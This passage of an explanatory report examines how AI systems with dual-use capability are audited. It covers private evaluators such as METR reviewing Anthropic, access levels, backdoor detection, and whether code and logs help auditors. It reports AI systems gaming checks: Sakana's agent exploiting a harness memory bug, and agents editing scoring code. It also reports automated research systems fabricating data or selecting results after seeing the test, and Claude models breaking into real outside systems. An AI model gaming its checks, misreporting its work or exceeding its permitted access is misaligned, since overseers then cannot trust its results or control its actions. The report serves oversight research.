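Conferences could change this because they decide which papers get published. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six large security conferences. In the table, "if relevant" means that a conference requires the item only in some cases or only encourages it.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of dual use |
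|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | If relevant |
| IEEE S&P | Yes | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No | Yes | No | No |
| ACM CCS | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant |
| NDSS | If relevant | Yes | If relevant | No |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No | No | No | No |

All six conferences can reject a paper that deals with ethics inadequately. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules, which require authors to identify the people their work could affect, weigh the harms, and explain their decision to go ahead. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two of guidance, so authors have to guess what the reviewers want. Four of the six also ask authors who have found new flaws for coordinated disclosure in at least some cases.

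Most of the 54 papers would have failed the stricter rules. Only 20 had a separate ethics section, and only four explicitly weighed the harms and explained the decision to proceed. But most of the 54 were published before the rules, so these counts are a baseline for later comparison and provide little evidence of whether researchers follow the rules.

Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will lead to many more mitigations, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by writing about harm. A team that attacks only its own test machines usually doesn't need an ethics review, and a team that uses known attacks has no new flaws to report. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly about the conditions of release and advice for defenders. Even USENIX Security lets authors list the remaining risks instead of offering a mitigation, so a team could publish its attack agent in full and meet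 that requirement by saying that criminals might use it.

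## The case for outside audit without publication

A team that keeps its attack agent private still has to give people a reason to believe its results. It could let a few outside experts examine everything, then publish only their conclusions. Supporters argue that good scrutiny depends on the auditors' skill, independence and access, so the system doesn't need to be public.

In 2023, Seger and colleagues suggested private auditors as a substitute for publication, and Anthropic now makes a similar argument about its own models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

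Published software may go unexamined, whereas an auditor has agreed to examine it. An auditor can also inspect unfinished models and training records, which no release would include, and talk to the people who built the system. The university team could invite another lab to spend a month with its flaw-finding agent, reading the code and logs and rerunning the tests on the team's machines. The agent would stay private, but everyone else would have to trust the other lab's findings.

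### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort what an outside evaluator can get into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Send queries and read the answers and written reasoning, with safeguards on or off | Also fine-tune it and see how probable it makes each word of an answer | Also read and change its internal calculations |
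| Training data | Which risky topics it includes and which topics the developer left out | Same as level 1 | A detailed breakdown, and how the developer selected the data |
| Software around the model | The developer's standing instructions and the tools the model can use | Also settings and connections to outside data | Also the design of the agent software |
| The developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
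| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week.

Even at level 3, auditors don't need their own copy of the weights. They can work in the developer's offices or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

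The levels are meant for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, so they leave out interviews with staff and records of how a company uses its computing power. Auditors need both to answer questions about the company itself, such as whether it follows its own safety rules.

### Why limited access makes auditors miss problems

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who can only query the model has about a 10 percent chance of seeing that answer in 1,000 tries. If the auditor can see the probability the model assigns to each word, they can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear.

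A model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could query the model for years without finding the backdoor. Charnock and colleagues report that querying has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, and that examining a model's internal calculations can uncover dangerous behaviour that queries miss.

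Safeguards can also mislead an auditor, because a model that refuses a task may look unable to do it. The auditor can check for this by switching the safeguards off, reading the model's reasoning, or fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Auditors with three weeks or less can usually run only existing tests, and they seldom have time to repeat the ones that failed. More access of one kind doesn't make up for too little of another. An auditor with a week can't make much use of thousands of pages of documents, and one who has all the training data may still be unable to find a backdoor through queries.

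The evidence for the highest level of access comes mostly from models whose weights were already public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried, on a closed model, the methods that need this access. Separate evidence comes from experiments on what auditors find with code and logs.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Someone who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, records of what auditors do and confidentiality agreements can handle most of these risks, and that leading companies could clearly offer level 2 access now. They relied on public descriptions of past evaluations, so some companies may already give more access than they have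 disclosed.

### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic is the best test so far of whether an audit can replace publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August with parts removed, assessed the danger of misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe undetected misalignment, and that if they did, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low.

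Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore less reassuring as models become more capable.

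The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, and only someone with private access could have known this.

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before, in a review of a risk report from February. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. So an auditor can publish unwelcome findings even when it needs the developer's goodwill.

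Preparing for an auditor can also reveal problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of computer security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

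### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's second major study of 2026 involved much more than reading a report. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

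In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does part of the research. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks is probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.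 METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but was very unsure.

Outsiders could hardly have reached this estimate from the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. In this case, the audit gave the public information that publishing the weights of every released model couldn't have provided.

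METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same report was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

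The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) judged that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

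### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out.

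One of METR's most consequential findings is that it saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers can argue about whether the figure from the test scores should be 1.4 or 1.9, but they can't check the reasoning about whether research could keep accelerating.

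METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. A second group of analysts would be especially useful when the evidence is this ambiguous, but the redactions prevent anyone else from analyzing it.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This could well be a safety reason, since faster progress elsewhere would leave everyone less time to prepare. But a company would also want this for purely commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason counted. The argument for private audits is easiest to accept for working attacks or virus designs, which could hurt people if published, but here the arrangement also protected trade secrets.

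An auditor could judge whether each redaction is justified, but METR hasn't always done so. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The complete study could also be shown to a second body with its own authority. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but he wants the US Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

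### Trusting the auditor

Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR, and some don't. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no power Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

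Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison fails on the point that matters most to Gyges, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor and METR has never had comparable authority over Anthropic.

METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. It doesn't rule out a subtler effect on which questions METR asks or how it interprets ambiguous data, and nobody without the private evidence can test for that. It helps that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but METR's research depends on access, so a good relationship with the company is still valuable to it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with METR and given it access and free use of their models.

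The terms improved in October, a month after Gyges wrote. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. This is a real improvement on the risk report review, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether. But Anthropic chose to make the change, and it could also choose to end the arrangement.

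Few organisations could take METR's place. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand the most advanced models, know how tests of them go wrong, and hold no shares in the company. In October it named two other evaluators it was working with, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. A second auditor could run such tests and compare the results, so readers would have to take less on trust.

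METR's study of research speed took about 27 person-weeks to answer one group of questions at one company. Repeating it at six companies would take about 165 person-weeks, or more than three years of one person's work, and the answers would soon be out of date. An evaluator that does this work for most of the industry also becomes hard to replace if it makes a mistake.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

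Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the company as saying that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

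The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

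Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling how confidential information leaves the company, even when it goes to an evaluator. Private audits need such controls, because developers won't open their records if staff can pass on anything they like. Korbak's account covers only the reason for his own dismissal.

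The case could still weaken audits even if OpenAI was entirely right. An employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed may decide to tell an auditor as little as possible, and the auditor will not know what is missing. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing before an audit on what staff may tell the auditor, and by letting staff speak without a manager present. Staff who follow those rules would also need protection if the company dislikes the result.

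Published software has less of this weakness because anyone can examine it without asking an employee. But auditors could use it to answer only some of their questions, since code and weights contain little evidence of whether managers ignored a warning or why a company shortened a test.

### The White House deadline

The US government has asked the largest developers to use outside auditors. Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. According to Anthropic, the pledge is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

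The pledge had no deadline until 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards for those controls are due. At first, the auditors may have to choose their own standards or use the company's. Anthropic already has METR inside its offices and may not need to change much.

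A deadline for hiring an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor will see, who counts as independent, whether the auditor may publish over the company's objections, or who decides on redactions. One company could offer a week of queries while another opened its training records, and both could say they had hired an outside auditor. Since the commitments are voluntary, a company that dismissed a critical auditor in February might get bad publicity and annoy the White House, but it wouldn't have broken a law.

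## Do auditors find more when they have the code and logs?

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much it helps outside auditors to have a team's code and trace logs as well as its finished paper. They studied AI scientist systems, which use language models to do research from hypothesis to paper. Sometimes nobody watches the experiments, so the code and logs may be the only record of how such a system got its result.

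### An invented research task

Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a new problem for the test, because a system might have succeeded on a well-known one if its language model had seen the answers in training. The data are rows of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule labels each row "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The systems had to develop a method that learns the rule from examples, test the method, and write a paper about it.

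Researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train a method on one part, compare versions of it on another (the validation data), and keep the test data for a single check at the end. Because Luo and colleagues had made all the data themselves, they could set a separate trap for each of four research errors:

| Error | What it means | The trap |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | Testing a method on datasets where high scores are easy | 20 datasets of increasing difficulty with meaningless names, from which the system had to choose four |
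| Data leakage | Letting a method learn from the test data | Wrong labels on 20 or 30 percent of the test data, so that an honest method should score no more than about 80 or 70 percent |
| Metric misuse | Reporting whichever score looks better | Two equally valid scores, one of which the researchers had pushed down |
| Post-hoc selection | Running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test result | Five finished experiments with their test results reversed, so that the weakest in training and validation looked best on the test |

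### What the systems did wrong

Agent Laboratory mostly chose its benchmarks by their place in the list. It took the first four in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest group of datasets when it was given the best earlier score on each dataset, compared with 18 percent when it wasn't.

Neither system trained on the test data. But both sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or made up new data, without mentioning it in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 did this in five of 20 runs, and in three of those it reported 100 percent accuracy.

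Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked whichever score made their results look better, but the choices were still arbitrary. One score gave extra weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. When the task description listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs. When the colour score came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead.

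Post-hoc selection was the clearest failure. Before the researchers reversed the test results, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment that was best in training and validation 82 percent of the time and never chose the weakest. After the reversal, it chose the weakest 49 percent of the time. Agent Laboratory made the same mistake less often, choosing the weakest 1 percent of the time before the reversal and 10 percent after. In both systems, the component that decides which experiment to pursue had access to the test results.

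This error is very hard to detect from a paper. If a system runs five experiments and reports only the one with the best result, the paper can look exactly like an honest report of a single experiment.

### The automated auditor

Luo and colleagues then built an auditor from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each error, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the error and half without. They told the auditor which error to look for and how to recognise it. In one condition they gave it only the paper, and in the other they also gave it the logs and code.

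| Error | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half of the projects had the error, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. An accuracy of 51 percent therefore means the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers.

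Luo and colleagues also report the F1 score, which rose from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged projects that really have the error) with recall (the share of projects with the error that the auditor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Out of 100 flawed and 100 sound projects, the auditor with logs and code flagged about 78 flawed ones and 30 sound ones. Its precision was 78/108, or 0.72, and its recall was 0.78, which gives an F1 of 0.75. This is only modestly better than the 0.67 an auditor would score by flagging all 200 projects.

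False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where fewer projects may have a given error. If 100 of 1,000 projects had it, this auditor would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 that didn't. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right, and a person would have to check them all. That is still much better than auditing the papers alone, where only about one warning in ten would be right, the same as picking projects at random.

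The experiment probably overstates how much code and logs help auditors find data leakage. The systems hadn't made this error, so Luo and colleagues planted it by changing the code to train on the test data and altering the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it gave auditors no sign of the leakage. They also planted cases of metric misuse. The gains of 15 points for benchmark choice and 16.5 for post-hoc selection, which the systems did on their own, are probably a better guide than the 34.5 points for leakage.

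The results also don't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. This matters to a team that would publish its agent's code but keep the logs private because they contain working attacks. And logs can't help auditors find an error that doesn't show up in them.

### What other audits found in the files

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) provides a second comparison, in research on how neural networks work internally. It describes an AI auditor that reads the paper and runs the code. The auditor found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. When it did not have the code or could not run it, its agreement with human evaluators fell to about 45 percent.

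Human experts have noticed the same advantage. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist praised an AI reviewer for finding a bias in the code that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone". Several others also commended AI reviewers for checking the code.

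Auditors can find some errors only by checking a paper against its code and logs. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 reviews of papers written by an automated research system, in which reviewers compared every claim with the code, logs and raw outputs. The most common problem was poor experimental design (22.7 percent), which a careful reader could often spot without the files. But the reviewers also found papers that didn't match their code, and numbers they couldn't trace to any experiment.

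Logs can also show that an AI agent is better than its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Some agents had found the answers online or changed the scoring code to report success, while a scoring bug had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 percent. Kirgis and colleagues also read logs from a test in which agents handle requests from airline customers. Because of mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks, the test had understated how often agents succeeded on all five tries by nearly half. For a dual-use agent, a score that is too low may be the worse mistake, because it could make a dangerous system look safe to release.

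Auditors who have the code and logs still have to find the relevant evidence in them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system that keeps an organised record of where each claim came from. AI auditors were more accurate with its records than with those of two other systems, one of which had left its logs, code and results in a single unstructured folder. Even a strong auditor missed errors when the evidence was in the files but scattered across separate experiments. The developers were comparing their own system with rivals, so an independent comparison would be useful.

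In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems. About 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent had released logs or random seeds (the starting values that let someone repeat a program's random choices). If Luo and colleagues are right about post-hoc selection, auditors who have the code but no record of the discarded experiments lack much of what they need.

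### Reproducing results with and without code

The studies described so far are about finding errors, but auditors can also test a paper by trying to reproduce its results. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22 without contacting the original researchers.

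| Outcome | Code and data shared | Only data shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 5 | 1 |
| Partly reproduced | 1 | 4 |
| Failed | 1 | 5 |
| No result | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 15 |

The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86 percent), but only five of the 15 with data alone (33 percent). A paper counts as at least partly reproduced if every experiment the team completed agreed with the paper. The team completed all the experiments for only three of the 22 papers. One paper with code counts as reproduced even though the team completed only one of its ten experiments.

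With so few papers, the difference could be luck. The team at least partly reproduced 11 of the 22 papers. If sharing code made no difference, the chance that at least six of the seven papers with code would be among those 11 is about 3.2 percent by Fisher's exact test. An equally large difference in the opposite direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. If the team had failed to reproduce one more of the papers with code, the p-value would have been about 0.17.

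If only full successes count, the result is five of seven with code against one of 15 without, and the p-value is about 0.004. But choosing that comparison after seeing the results would make the p-value unreliable. The evidence favours sharing code, but the exact figures of 86 and 33 percent are too uncertain to rely on.

Even if the difference is real, the code may not explain all of it. Careful researchers may be more likely to share their code and also less likely to make mistakes. A fairer test would have some teams reproduce papers using their public code and other teams reproduce the same papers without it.

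Raff (2019) ran roughly half of that test in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. He tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at any code their authors had released, and succeeded with 162 (about 63 percent). Papers with released code weren't significantly easier or harder to rebuild (p = 0.213).

If people who share code simply did better work, their papers should have been easier to rebuild, but Raff did not find this. That is some evidence against the idea that careful authors explain the whole difference. However, authors who release code may also leave details out of the paper, which might have cancelled out the effect of better work.

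Differences between the two studies may explain why Raff reproduced 63 percent of papers without code, while Gundersen and colleagues got 33 percent. Raff had no 40-hour limit, and one paper took four and a half years of occasional work. Raff also chose papers out of personal interest, many of them for a software library Raff was writing, while Gundersen and colleagues covered a wider range of AI with less experience in each area. Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a cluster of computers, as much of today's AI research does.

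Contact with the original researchers may sometimes make up for missing code. Raff wrote to the researchers behind 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply, but only one of the other 24. Some of this difference could be because a reply encouraged Raff to keep trying. It is still a point in favour of private audits, in which the auditor can question the team.

Rerunning code that has a bug will reproduce the bug along with the result. An auditor who writes new code from a description of the method probably won't make the same mistake, and will also find out whether the description is complete.

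AI agents now do some of this work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one main result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The best agent succeeded with 41 percent of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27 percent of those without weights, and 15 percent of those without code. Each group contained different papers, so authors' habits could again explain part of the difference. None of the agents used a leading model of late 2026, and better models might need the code less. Even with all the files, the best agent failed on most papers. Lack of computing power wasn't usually the reason, since failed attempts used on average 29 percent of what the agents were allowed.

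### More researchers now share their code

Publishing code has become normal in AI research. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with open code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024. The share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. (Happe and Cito, who counted differently, found public code for 39 percent of the hacking agents they examined.)

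Four of the conferences introduced checklists that ask authors about code, data and other details, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. Across all the conferences, the share of papers with open code was already growing by about 4.2 percentage points a year between 2014 and 2018, and it grew by 5.8 points a year from 2019. At NeurIPS, the rate hardly changed, from 5.0 points a year before the checklist to 4.9 after.

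Coakley and colleagues compared such trends for seven kinds of documentation at each of the five conferences, treating ICLR's optional statement as its checklist. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper after the checklist, about as many as would be expected by chance. The checklists may still have helped, since growth usually slows once most people have adopted a practice. But many researchers were willing to share code before anyone required them to say whether they had.

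Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. They didn't rerun any experiments to get these figures. They took the success rates from Gundersen and colleagues and applied them to the papers of each year. In 2024, 64 percent of papers had open code and data, and another 27 percent had open data only:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

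The remaining 9 percent used private data and add nothing to the total. The estimate depends on results from 22 papers, none newer than 2016. With so few papers, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 49 to 97 percent for papers with code and data and from 15 to 58 percent for papers with data only. The estimate for 2024 would be about 35 percent using both lower ends and about 78 percent using both upper ends.

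The language model also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code, and the link may be dead or the code incomplete. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier study of computer science papers in which researchers could run the shared code in only 48 percent of cases. They describe their figures as approximations. The growth in code sharing is well supported, but estimates of how much more reproducible AI research has become are still largely guesses.

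### How much of the benefit needs publication

The auditor that Luo and colleagues built did better because it had the logs and code, and it would have done equally well if nobody else could see them. Rerunning an experiment also works just as well with code from a private folder. For finding errors in a single project, nearly all of the measured benefit therefore comes from access rather than publication. This assumes that the auditor has enough time and gets everything, though levels of access differ a lot.

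*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the STAI-X 2026 conference checked 36 accepted papers before publication. Authors put their code in private repositories, so the conference could audit it without making it public. An AI agent tried to reproduce 133 tables and figures, with 30 minutes for each. Human reviewers approved 20 of the problems it raised, in ten papers. These included missing code, programs that crashed, and code that did something different from what the paper described.

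The STAI-X agent also relied on the authors' account of what their code should do. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten papers, the agent asked for explanations or repairs in 58 percent of its assessments with that account and 72 percent without it. Some of the difference probably comes from misunderstandings that the authors had cleared up in advance. But authors could also use such an account to explain away a real problem. In a separate experiment that Dong and colleagues cite, researchers got an AI system to judge papers more favourably by rewriting only the authors' explanations.

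Public audits can be far larger. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 volunteers used coding agents in 2026 to examine 2,226 papers from ICML, another leading AI conference, in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one false or disputed claim in 23 percent of the papers. Not all of the papers came with code, and Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the volunteers' agents, says many AI papers don't. But anyone could take part, and no author had to agree to an audit.

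Publication also lets people check the auditors. For 242 of the ICML papers, independent teams got conflicting results. In one case, the people checking a paper had compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew a claim that the paper was wrong. If a single private auditor makes such a mistake, readers may never learn of it.

Users of public code find problems even when nobody has organised an audit. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) used problems that people had reported with the public code of machine-learning papers to build a test of AI auditors that covers 1,149 papers. Some of these people presumably just wanted to use the software, and a private audit would not have included them.

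None of these studies gave the same software to invited auditors and to the public and compared what each found, so how much publication adds is unknown. The benefit is probably large for ordinary research, where thousands of papers need checking and the code is harmless. For a single dangerous agent, a few auditors with all the code and logs could find most of what a larger group would, especially if they work separately and the team that built the agent doesn't choose them all.

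## Do audits change what developers do?

An audit can find a fault that nobody fixes. Even if a fix follows, the developer may have planned it already. If an auditor reports a fault in March and the developer releases a better version in June, the dates alone don't show that the audit prompted the improvement.

The evidence that an audit changed what a developer did is stronger if the developer credits the auditor, if the fix addresses the specific fault the auditor reported, and if similar unaudited developers did not improve. Someone other than the developer should also retest the system, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work.

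### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. AI researchers usually call ready-made kernels through PyTorch, a standard software library. A faster kernel makes a model cheaper to train and run, but few people can write one. Sakana said its agent's kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

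Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that their agent matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public benchmark. They reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. The agent used language models to propose kernels and an evaluation harness to time them and check their outputs against PyTorch's. The fastest correct kernels became examples for the next round.

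Sakana published about 30,000 of these kernels under an open licence, with the PyTorch code they were meant to replace, the measured speeds and the error messages. Anyone with a suitable processor could rerun them. Within days, outsiders had failed to reproduce the claimed speeds, and a Twitter user called main_horse found that the agent had exploited a memory bug in the harness. Some kernels had escaped the check for correct answers. In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), Jack Clark compared this to the system grading its own work.

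Reused memory can defeat such a check. In a simplified example, the task is to double the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The harness runs PyTorch first, gets 2, 4 and 6, and releases the memory holding that answer without erasing it. The new kernel happens to be assigned the same memory for its output, does no calculation, and returns what is already there. The answers match, so the harness marks the kernel correct and records an extremely short running time. Sakana had itself thrown out some early results because the agent was reusing PyTorch's answers.

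By 24 February Sakana had admitted the exploit and said that the agent could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. It had written "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers," tightened the harness and promised a revised paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, says Ha put the real gain closer to 10 to 100 percent (a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times).

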